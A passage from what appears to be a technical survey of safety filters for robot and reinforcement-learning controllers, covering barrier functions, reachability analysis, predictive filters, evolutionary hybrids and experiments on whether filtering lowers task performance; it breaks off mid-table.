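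A filter called gatekeeper also checks later switching times, up to ten seconds ahead in this test, and lets the main controller continue if any of them works. With gatekeeper, the main controller was in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding, and the robot reached the goal. These are averages over only five trials. With parallel computation, gatekeeper took no longer per step than the simpler filter. But it has to predict the behaviour of both the obstacle and the main controller over several seconds, so it needs a copy of that controller to simulate.

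### Control barrier functions

A switch applies the backup fully or not at all. A control barrier function lets the filter make a smaller correction, which grows as the machine nears the edge of the safe set. The function h(x) is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define acceptable actions by how fast h may fall. In its simplest form, the condition is

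dh/dt ≥ −κh(x),

where κ is a positive gain. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose that the machine moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how it would drift without control and g describes the effect of the action u. At each time step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κh(x).

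The filter returns the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. Because the condition is linear in the action u, the filter only has to solve a quadratic programme, which computers can do fast enough to repeat at every step.

For example, if a robot at position x moves at a commanded speed u towards a wall at position 1, its remaining margin is h = 1 − x. The margin shrinks at rate u, so with a gain of 2 the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.5 the limit is 1, so a commanded speed of 0.5 passes unchanged. At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, so the filter reduces the same command to 0.2. If the command also includes sideways motion at 0.3, the filter leaves that part unchanged because it doesn't affect the margin.

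If a controller always requests 0.5, a filter with a gain of 2 first intervenes at x = 0.75. From there the robot slows smoothly and never quite reaches the wall. With a gain of 10, the filter would not intervene until x = 0.95, but it would need a faster computer. The robot can hit the wall if the computer holds each command for more than 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for a gain of 2.

Ames and colleagues prove that if an acceptable action exists in every state, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. The condition also helps after an unexpected push. If the designer places the boundary a little short of the wall and a shove puts the robot 0.05 past the boundary, the limit on speed becomes −0.1, so the filter makes the robot back away.

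### When no admissible action exists

Most robots can't change speed instantly. They command an acceleration, which has no immediate effect on the distance from the wall, so the condition above doesn't limit the action. Ames and colleagues describe a standard extension that limits the second derivative of h instead. For a robot with margin m and speed v, one version requires an acceleration u ≤ 4m − 4v.

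This can require more braking than the robot can deliver. With a margin of 0.5 and a speed of 0.9, the condition requires braking at 1.6. If the maximum is 1, the optimisation has no solution, but the robot is still safe because full braking would stop it in a distance of 0.405. At a speed of 1.1, the optimisation also has no solution, and the robot can't stop within the margin. The failed optimisation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready for when it fails.

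A better solution is to include the braking limit in the barrier function. Hobbs and colleagues use h = 2m − v², which is zero where the robot needs full braking to stop in time. With a gain of 2, a margin of 0.5 and a speed of 0.9, the filter now requires braking of 0.79, which the robot can achieve. The required braking never exceeds 1, even on the boundary.

For more complicated machines, the main difficulty is finding such a function. Automated searches exist for systems with polynomial equations, but they require a moderate to large amount of computation. Another option is to simulate a backup manoeuvre and define h as the smallest margin that occurs during it. This avoids the need for a formula for the safe set, but the filter must also calculate how that margin changes with the current state. In Kim and colleagues' corridor, a filter of this type left the proposed action unchanged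 in only 28.8% of steps, and the robot never reached the goal.

Two safety limits can also conflict even when a system could satisfy either one alone. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. A system with separate filters may deal with the more urgent danger first and then enter the forbidden airspace. An integrated filter can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop.

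### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly from the equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and a disturbance, such as wind, tries to cause it. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure in state x, negative if the system has already failed. The safety value V(x) is the smallest ℓ that occurs during a run from x when both sides play optimally.

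The computer divides the state space into a grid and starts with V = ℓ at every point. It then works backwards in short time steps Δt:

V_new(x) = min{V(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)Δt)},

where d is the disturbance. Each pass marks as unsafe the states from which the disturbance can force the machine into a state already marked. This resembles the backward calculation for a shield, but with distances instead of yes-or-no labels. As the time steps shrink, the rule becomes a differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs. When the values stop changing, the states where V is positive form the largest safe set, apart from the error due to the grid. If the calculation stops earlier, after the equivalent of ten seconds, the guarantee covers only the next ten seconds.

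The disturbance can make the safe set much smaller. Suppose a slope can reduce the robot's maximum braking of 1 by up to 0.2. The highest safe speed at a distance of 0.5 then falls from 1 to 0.89, so the robot travelling at 0.9 might not be able to stop in time.

The calculation also gives the best action in every state, so the filter needs no separate backup controller. It can leave the main controller alone until V is close to zero and then apply the best action. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a gentler alternative, the control barrier-value function, which allows V to fall while the machine is far from the boundary. An ideal filter would use the exact largest safe set and intervene only when an action would take the machine out of it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen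 and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with such a filter need not lower the final reward.

The grid makes reachability hard to scale. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional problem has 10,000 grid points, a four-dimensional one has 100 million, and a twelve-dimensional drone model has 10²⁴. Engineers have therefore usually computed the set in advance, which takes minutes to hours, and stored it as a table. The table goes out of date if the wind becomes stronger than they assumed. Bansal and colleagues review ways to split some systems into smaller parts and solve each separately.

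Faster hardware has removed the need for a stored table in small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recomputed the whole set on a workstation graphics processor in 9 milliseconds for a three-dimensional problem and 16 milliseconds for a four-dimensional one. A robot could repeat this calculation at every control step as its estimate of the wind changes. But the four-dimensional grid had only 31 points along each side. Two more dimensions would multiply the number of points by 961, and if the time grew in proportion, the calculation would take about 15 seconds.

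### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole safe set by searching for one safe plan from the current state. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the usual form. At each time step, the filter looks for a sequence of H actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Among these sequences, it picks one that stays as close as possible to what the main controller proposes. It applies only the first action, then plans again. Robust versions allow for model errors by predicting a set of possible states at each step.

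If the filter finds a plan at the start, it will always have one later, because it can take the previous plan, drop the action just carried out, and add one action from the terminal controller at the end. This property, called recursive feasibility, doesn't help if no plan exists at the start, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw random starting states for training and discard any for which the filter finds no plan.

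The length of the plan limits which states the filter can certify. Suppose the robot can decelerate at up to 1, the time step is 0.1 seconds and the terminal set contains only stationary states. A five-step plan can reduce the speed by only 0.5, so the filter finds no plan for a robot moving at 0.9, even if the wall is a kilometre away. A nine-step plan is long enough, but the filter must then solve a larger optimisation problem at every step.

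The guarantee also requires a bound on the model's errors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, working with a small drone, took this bound from the largest difference they observed between predicted and actual states, so a larger error on a later flight would break the assumption. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), some predictive filters can also guide a machine back into the safe set after an unexpected disturbance. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee that the machine settles towards a desired path, since a car can stay within its limits and still weave about.

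The four designs compare as follows, assuming that the model is correct:

| Design | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A model, a backup controller and a small set in which the backup can stay | The backup can always take over safely | Well, since each check simulates one or a few trajectories |
| Barrier function | A model and a function h with an acceptable action in every safe state | h never becomes negative | Well in use, but finding h gets harder |
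| Reachability | A model and bounds on the disturbance | No failure from any state in the largest safe set, up to grid error | Exponentially |
| Predictive filter | A model, bounds on its error and a terminal set | A safe plan always exists if one exists at the start | Moderately, with a larger optimisation at every step |

### Learned filters

A neural network can replace the reachability grid. One method trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at sampled states, which avoids storing a value for every grid point. Oh and colleagues list applications in walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed racing that grid methods cannot handle. Weekly and Bayen note that the learned value is quick to look up but harder to certify.

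A small error at the boundary can cause an accident. Suppose a network overestimates the highest safe speed by 5%, giving 1.05 instead of 1 at a distance of 0.5 from the wall. A robot that starts braking there at a speed of 1.05 will hit the wall at 0.32. Engineers could add a safety margin if they could prove a limit on the network's error, but tests on sampled states don't rule out a larger error elsewhere. The filter also takes its emergency action from the slope of the learned function, which may be wrong even where the value is right. Without a proof, tests of the filtered machine can support only a statistical certificate.

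Learning weakens the safety guarantee less when the network only proposes an escape plan and a separate program checks it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup controller's plans while the system runs instead of proving the controller safe in advance. If the backup's latest plan fails the check, the machine follows the most recent plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. An error in a network can make the filter intervene more often, but only an error in the model or the checking program can let an unsafe plan through.

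## Combining evolution with reinforcement learning for safety

Methods that combine evolution with reinforcement learning usually do most of their learning with gradients, which use feedback from every step, and use a population to explore or to favour safety.

Many methods that combine evolution with reinforcement learning for safety build on evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), which Khadka and Tumer published in 2018. As Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, a population of controllers runs in a simulator and stores its experience in a shared memory. A separate reinforcement learner trains on that memory, and a copy of the learner regularly replaces the worst controller in the population.

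ERL optimizes only reward. Later hybrids add safety, and most lower the measured cost in simulation but do not guarantee that any particular run will be safe. It is also hard to tell how much evolution contributes. Using a population adds runs, computation and finished controllers to choose from, and any of these could improve the results without evolution.

### Instincts that restrain a learner

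One early hybrid evolved a learned safety filter. In the design of Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, a policy network learns each new task by reinforcement learning, which involves trying random variations of its actions. An "instinct" network stays fixed during this learning and can dampen or redirect those actions. For each part of the action, it outputs an action of its own and a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out

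s × (policy action) + (1 − s) × (instinct action).

If the policy proposes moving 0.08 units towards a hazard and the instinct proposes moving 0.06 units away from it with s = 0.25, the agent moves 0.025 units away.

A genetic algorithm evolved 480 candidates, each with an instinct network, starting weights for the policy and a learning rate. Each candidate's policy trained to reach four goals in turn. The algorithm scored how close the policy came after learning and subtracted penalties for entering hazards along the way. Children inherited mutated starting weights but nothing the policy had learned.

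In the test, an agent on a flat plane had to find goals it could not see while avoiding four hazard zones. These are averages over 20 repetitions, and a distance score closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Distance score | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −13.3 | 75.9 |
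| Evolved pair with the instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Evolving a good starting policy was enough to prevent almost all violations. The instinct mainly helped by allowing the agent to reach its goals as well. It did not work well as a general filter, since a random policy under its control still committed 33.4 violations.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is also very uneven. Evaluating 480 candidates on four goals for 2,000 steps each takes about 3.8 million steps per generation. The ordinary learner had about 4,000 steps in total and no earlier training.

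A year later, Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, removed the evolutionary loop because it required heavy computation and they found it unnecessary. They trained a policy on a task without hazards and froze the policy. They then added hazards and trained the instinct by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for letting the policy make progress without collisions. The new instinct also received the policy's proposed action as an input, so that it could guard policies it had not been trained with.

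They tested this instinct in a modified version of Safety Gym, where a new policy had to learn to press buttons. With the instinct, the median training run had 608 violations in 64,500 episodes. Policies without it had far more, even when they had practised on a task with hazards beforehand. The policy with the instinct moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward. An instinct can make later learning much safer, but evolution is only one way to train it, and both versions have to make their early mistakes in a simulator.

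### Mutating a learner where it gets into trouble

Safety-Oriented Search (SOS), which Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) introduced in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives evolution a smaller role. PPO trains one controller for reward as usual. At regular intervals, the program carries out a short evolutionary search:

1. Copy the controller several times and mutate the copies.
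2. Run the copies and the original for a number of episodes.
3. Keep each copy that earns at least as much reward as the original at no greater cost.
4. Among these copies and the original, choose the one that best follows a few safety rules, and continue PPO training from there.

The mutations depend on a record of states in which the controller incurred a cost. For each weight in the network, the program measures how strongly the actions in those states depend on it, and divides the weight's random change by this sensitivity. A random change of 0.01 becomes 0.005 for a weight with a sensitivity of 2, but 0.1 for a weight with a sensitivity of 0.1. This prevents large changes in behaviour near danger. The calculation ignores the direction of each effect, so only the selection in steps 3 and 4 favours safer actions.

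The safety rules are simple, such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or move backwards". Proving how often each network breaks them would have extended a training run from a couple of hours to more than 48, so SOS estimates the rate from samples. In the experiments, the estimate was within 0.5% of the formal result, but sampling doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

Marchesini and colleagues tested SOS on six Safety Gym tasks with ten random seeds. They compared it with PPO, CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO and interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which adds a penalty that grows steeply near the cost limit. They set the constrained methods' cost limit to the cost SOS had reached by the end of training. SOS earned about as much reward as PPO at about the same cost as the Lagrangian method, which often learned to stand still or drive in circles. SOS therefore made a better trade-off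 at that level of cost, but designers can't set a cost limit for it.

Extra computation does not easily explain this result, because the comparison counted the additional episodes that SOS used, and running the copies in parallel kept the increase in training time to about 4%. Having more policies to choose from is not enough to explain it either. When Marchesini and colleagues replaced their mutations with plain random ones on one task, the search earned less reward and had a higher cost than PPO.

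That result also weakens their argument that SOS can do no worse than PPO because it accepts only improvements. When test episodes are limited, a worse copy can look better, and episodes used for testing cannot be used for learning.

*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) tested the mutations without the safety rules, again with ten seeds and the same four comparison methods. On a 12-jointed Safety Gym robot, the Lagrangian method stayed within its safety cost limit but never learned to walk. The mutation method earned about as much reward as CPO and IPO at a much lower safety cost. It also balanced reward and safety cost better than the other methods on a simulated wheeled robot navigating a room, though PPO earned more reward at a higher safety cost. Neither paper added periodic selection to the constrained methods, so it is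 unclear how much those methods would have gained from it.

### A population that ignores the limit

ERL keeps its population permanently, whereas SOS uses one only briefly during each search. A permanent population can undermine a safety limit that applies only to the learner. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by penalising the learner for violations while still selecting the population for reward alone. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, violations fell quickly, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The population had filled the shared memory with experience from controllers that ignored the limit, and the learner was training on that experience.

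Evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL) also uses cost to select the population. It orders the controllers by stochastic ranking, which repeatedly compares neighbours in a list. The ranking usually puts safe controllers ahead of unsafe ones, but with a fixed probability it compares two controllers by reward alone, so a controller with a very high reward and a tiny violation can survive. ECRL gives each member of the population its own Lagrange multiplier.

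Hu and colleagues compared ECRL with several hybrid and constrained methods on five simulated robots. The safety constraint limited average motor torque, so it concerned strain on the machinery. Each method trained for a million steps, with five runs per task. Every method met the limit on Ant, a four-legged robot, but only ECRL met it on Hopper and Swimmer. No method met it on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, though ECRL came closest.

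The methods trained for the same number of steps, so additional experience does not explain ECRL's advantage, but their penalties differed. RCPO, a rival method, started with a multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.00001. If the torque exceeded the limit by 0.2, a thousand updates would raise the multiplier by only 0.002. ECRL drew its population's multipliers at random between 0 and 1, and its learner applied them when training on the population's experience. Some of ECRL's advantage may therefore come from much larger penalties. Large penalties alone did not help the hybrids, since ECRL performed worse on most tasks without stochastic ranking. Testing RCPO with a larger starting multiplier would have shown whether it needed a population, but Hu and colleagues did not do this.

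### Fifty controllers for a damaged aircraft

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra and van Kampen, 2024) uses a hybrid method, SERL, to control an aircraft after a fault. SERL trains networks to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation II so that the aircraft follows commanded pitch and roll angles. It evolves a population of 10 or 50 controllers alongside a learner trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by adding noise to its actions.

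SERL trains each child to imitate its two parents instead of mixing their weights directly. In each state, the child learns to copy the parent whose action the learner forecasts will earn more reward. Mutations follow the SOS method, with sensitivity measured in states where the aircraft is close to stalling or has rolled more than 60 degrees.

Gavra and van Kampen trained the controllers only in normal flight, then tested them in normal flight, with six faults such as iced wings, and in three other conditions such as a gust of wind. SERL followed the commands more accurately than TD3 in nine of the ten cases, all except the jammed rudder. When the ailerons could move only one degree either way, the best controller from the population of 50 had 45% less error than TD3. When the elevator lost most of its effect, the error was 6.4% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

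These results favour SERL because Gavra and van Kampen chose the best member of its population separately for each case, so different controllers could represent it in different faults. Fifty separately trained TD3 controllers might also include one that copes well with a damaged aileron, but they did not test this. The larger population also needed about five times as much experience as TD3 to reach a similar reward. In service, the aircraft would have to select a controller to suit the fault during flight, a problem Gavra and van Kampen leave to future work.

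There is better evidence that evolution produces smoother control. TD3's commands jittered, probably in part because it trained with noisy actions, whereas evolution explores by changing the network's weights. On a scale where zero is perfectly smooth, TD3 scored about −1,500 and the population of 50 averaged −5. However, a standard smoothness penalty also made TD3 much smoother, and it then earned about as much reward as SERL. The fault tests used TD3 without this penalty, and its aggressive commands seem to have hurt its performance when the ailerons were damaged.

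Gavra and van Kampen state that their mutations only discourage unsafe exploration and that the resulting controllers have no safety guarantee. They call for flight tests before anyone relies on the method.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Hu's next method kept stochastic ranking but dropped the gradient-trained learner. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolution strategy to assign delivery jobs to driverless vehicles in a factory or warehouse. Jobs arrive unpredictably and vehicles break down. The aim is to finish all the jobs quickly while keeping the average delay below 50 time units. The controller receives its reward and cost only after the last job, so reinforcement learning loses its usual advantage of feedback at every step.

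The program trains on several records of past jobs. It more often chooses records on which its controllers perform poorly or have trained little. It ranks controllers only against others that ran on the same record, so that a mediocre controller doesn't rank highly just because its record was easy.

The method met the limit on delays in 100% of training cases and 97% of new ones. RCPOM, a constrained reinforcement learning method introduced in an earlier paper by Hu for the same problem, met it in 60% and 63%. Every learning method trained for a million steps with five random seeds. Hu and colleagues also gave the rival methods the same procedure for choosing records, and their own method still had the best overall results. This is stronger evidence that evolution improved the results than most of the earlier experiments provide, though the problem suits evolution unusually well. The new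 cases were also noisy variations of the training cases, and a late delivery is a mild safety failure.

Other researchers continue to combine gradient-based learning with evolving populations. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) joins PPO to a genetic algorithm, and *SafeEvolve* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that use software tools. SafeEvolve evolves a text safety prompt and skill library, using paired test runs to accept or reject changes. It then trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning with that text in place, using an automatic verifier's scores as the reward.

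## Whether a hard filter lowers performance

Many researchers have found that hard filters make controllers worse at their tasks. A filter keeps a learning controller away from some states, so the controller may never learn useful behaviour close to the limits. A controller trained without the filter hasn't learned to allow for it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe how such a controller keeps issuing commands that would cross a limit while the filter keeps blocking them, which makes the machine oscillate. The machine can also get stuck. Suppose a controller always steers straight at its goal and a round pillar is directly in the way. A barrier filter removes the part of each command that points into the pillar. At the pillar's edge, the whole command points into it, so the robot stops there permanently.

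Oh and colleagues argue that filtering need not lower performance. They claim that a controller loses nothing in the long run if the filter blocks only what it must and stays on during both training and use. The robot at the pillar could then learn to steer around it, because standing still earns no reward.

### The filter as part of the world

Oh and colleagues proved this in October 2025 and published the result in 2026. Their proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let Ω* be the largest safe set, and call an action safe if every state that could follow it lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ returns a safe action whatever the controller proposes, and returns every safe proposal unchanged. The filtered decision process has the states in Ω* and the original actions, but its transitions and rewards depend on what the filter lets through:

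P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem has three parts. The machine stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered process, because that is also a Markov decision process. If a controller's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, the controller and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best controller that never fails.

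The last part holds because the two problems offer the same choices. The best achievable value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max [r + γ E V(s′)],

where the maximum covers the available actions. In the original problem, those are the safe actions. In the filtered process, the controller may propose anything, but the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the maximum is the same. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the best values must agree.

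For example, suppose a robot near a wall can move at a slow, medium or fast speed, worth 3, 5 and 8 points, but the fast speed leads to a crash. If the filter replaces fast with medium, proposing slow, medium or fast earns 3, 5 or 5 points. If it replaces fast with slow, they earn 3, 5 or 3. The best result is 5 either way, so the choice of replacement affects only how easily the robot learns. The robot loses the 8 points it could have earned by ignoring the crash, but it would lose them under any method that forbids crashes.

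The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter and the environment do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that every episode starts in the safe set. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, the safe set may be empty. The result also applies in the limit of training, given enough exploration. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots. If the filters are perfect and both players restrict themselves to safe actions, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on in the filtered game is also one that neither can improve on in the original game. In a simulated game where four-legged robots race to each other's touchdown line, the paper's filtered controllers had the highest win rate against eight other safe learning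 methods. The filters in those tests were neural networks, so they only approximated the perfect filters in the theorem.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to drive to a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for circling quickly but had to stay inside a wall. They trained the controllers with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions.

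The experiment used two filters that shared a learned backup controller. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other, a simplex filter, simulated up to 100 steps of the backup and required the car to come to a safe stop. The experiment compared these with CPO and SAC without a filter, which ended the episode at each violation. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 training steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task.

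The simulating filter allowed no violations on either task. Filtering with the neural network's estimates allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method. On the Goal task, the filtered controllers did as well as unfiltered SAC. CPO had a much lower return after the same number of steps and only caught up with longer training. On the Circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a significantly higher return than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast circling often leads to collisions with the wall, so the filter prevented many wasted trials. The Goal task has fewer dangerous routes, and filtering sped up learning less there.

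These results show that an imperfect filter need not lower performance, but the comparison leaves out a large amount of earlier training. The backup controller and its safety estimate had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to the Goal task. One such filter can serve many tasks with the same machine and hazards, so this training need not be repeated for each task. The simulating filter also had an exact model, because it used the same simulator as the test.

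### When the filter is too strict

If a filter forbids some safe actions, the same proof shows only that training can find the best controller among those the filter permits. In the three-speed example, a filter that also blocked the medium speed would leave the robot with 3 points instead of 5, however long it trained.

If a filter is designed for half of a robot's actual braking strength, the highest speed it allows at each distance from a wall falls by 29%, because that speed is proportional to the square root of the braking strength. A robot that follows this limit as it slows down takes 41% longer to reach the wall. Strict filters can also prevent a robot from reaching its goal, as one of the barrier filters did in Kim and colleagues' corridor.

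Training with a strict filter cannot remove these losses, but it may matter more than training with a permissive one. A strict filter changes more of the controller's proposed actions, so a controller trained without it is less prepared for those changes.

### Many proposals, one action

The theorem shows that a good controller exists in the filtered process, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a common cause, which they call action aliasing. Filters that return the closest safe action turn many different proposals into the same one. If the speed limit near a wall is 0.2, proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 5 all become 0.2, with the same reward and next state.

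This is a problem for actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) forecasts the return of each action. For an actor without randomness, the policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[∇π_θ(s) ∇q(s, a)],

where the gradient of the critic's forecast q is taken with respect to the action a. The actor therefore changes its action in whichever direction q rises. Suppose the best speed is 0.1 and the actor proposes 0.5. An accurate critic gives the same forecast for every speed above 0.2, so its slope at 0.5 is zero and the actor has no reason to slow down.

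Designers can instead make the filter the last layer of the actor. The critic then scores only the actions that the machine carries out, and the learning program computes how the filtered action changes with the proposed one. In this example the filtered action is min(a, 0.2), which is constant when a is above 0.2, so the gradient is still zero there. If the action has several components, the gradient vanishes only in the direction perpendicular to the limit, so the actor can still learn to move along the wall.

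Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the critic learns about the filter from experience or the filter is a layer of the actor. Training goes wrong differently in the two cases. A critic that learns about the filter from experience is never exact, and its errors often produce a nonzero gradient where the true gradient is zero. When the filter is a layer of the actor, the gradient at those points is exactly zero, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

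Controllers that choose actions at random have another way to avoid this problem. An actor that proposes 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, will propose less than 0.2 about 7% of the time, so it can discover that slower is better. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for one class of such methods, which predict the value of states instead of actions.

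They also tested three remedies:

- With the filter in the environment, subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the filtered action.
- With the filter in the actor, add the same squared distance to the actor's training loss. This considers only the current step and can move proposals to the edge of the safe region but not inside it.
- With the filter in the actor, train a second critic to forecast all future penalties. This can move proposals well inside the limit.

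The four test tasks were to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor, steer around obstacles, and run a building's battery and heat pump. These are the average returns with TD3, over seven training runs, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table gives the best result from four penalty weights:

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in actor | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
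|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the actor without a remedy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks. With the better of the two remedies, this approach matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on all four tasks, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

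Like other fixed penalties, the reward penalty has to suit the task. It helped most on the quadrotor, where a penalty weight of 2 reduced the filter's interventions from about 194 per episode to 46. On the pendulum, the filter rarely intervened, so the penalty had little to correct, and the same weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to danger, every penalty weight made the randomised method A2C worse.

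### Training a drone with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much a controller gains from training with its filter. They used PPO to teach a simulated Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following it exactly would break the limits. A predictive safety filter corrected the controller's actions.

They made three changes to ordinary training. The filter corrected actions during training, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The controllers without these changes trained unfiltered, and some received a fixed penalty for each violation instead. The highest possible return was 250:

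| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

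For the controller with no penalty, adding the filter after training reduced the return by about 10%. Training with the filter recovered over half of that loss. The remaining loss is not clearly a flaw in the filter, because the unfiltered controllers earned part of their return outside the permitted area.

A simple violation penalty recovered nearly as much performance as training with the filter. The best controller trained with the penalty had a filtered return of 210.3, against 214.1 for the best controller trained with the filter, and both figures had a spread of about 14 points. Training with the filter had a much clearer benefit for safety during training. The few remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the filter's limits so that it could always find a plan. They also tried CPO, which failed to learn the task.

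In a separate comparison, the filtered controllers reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so in a simulator they needed roughly twice the computing time. On a real drone, where each step uses flying time and risks a crash, the smaller number of steps would matter more.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained controllers for a flat version of the task in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375. The controller trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, and the best one trained with the filter scored 316.1, a gain of 20% compared with 7% in simulation. They suggest that the gain may have been larger on the real drone because its filter was stricter, to allow for larger errors in the model. A controller trained with only a violation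 penalty scored 311.7, so most of the improvement came from teaching the controller about the limits in some form, which did not require training with the filter.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to act as rarely as they safely can, and reports a benefit from using the filter and its penalty together. Removing them shortened the average time between actions from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole, with smaller reductions on a pendulum and a quadrotor. The experiment does not separate their effects because it removed both at once. *FAITH* (2026) leaves the penalty out and relies on the controller to adapt to the filter's interventions.

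### Taking the filter away

The drone results also show that a controller can become dependent on the filter. With a correction penalty of 1, removing the filter reduced the return from 214 to 31. With a penalty of 10, removing it left the return unchanged, but the drone still broke its limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with penalties.

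Some designers want to remove it anyway. A humanoid robot has little computing power to spare, and its noisy sensors may not tell a filter accurately where it is. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train a controller with a barrier filter and then deploy it alone. During training, the filter corrects each unsafe command, and a safety reward teaches the controller not to need the correction:

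r_safety = min(m, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, and m is the margin by which the proposal meets the barrier condition, which is negative if the proposal fails. A safe proposal scores zero. If the robot proposes a speed of 0.5 where the limit is 0.2, then m = −0.3. With σ = 0.5, the other terms add −0.3, for a total of about −0.6 before weighting.

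Yang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
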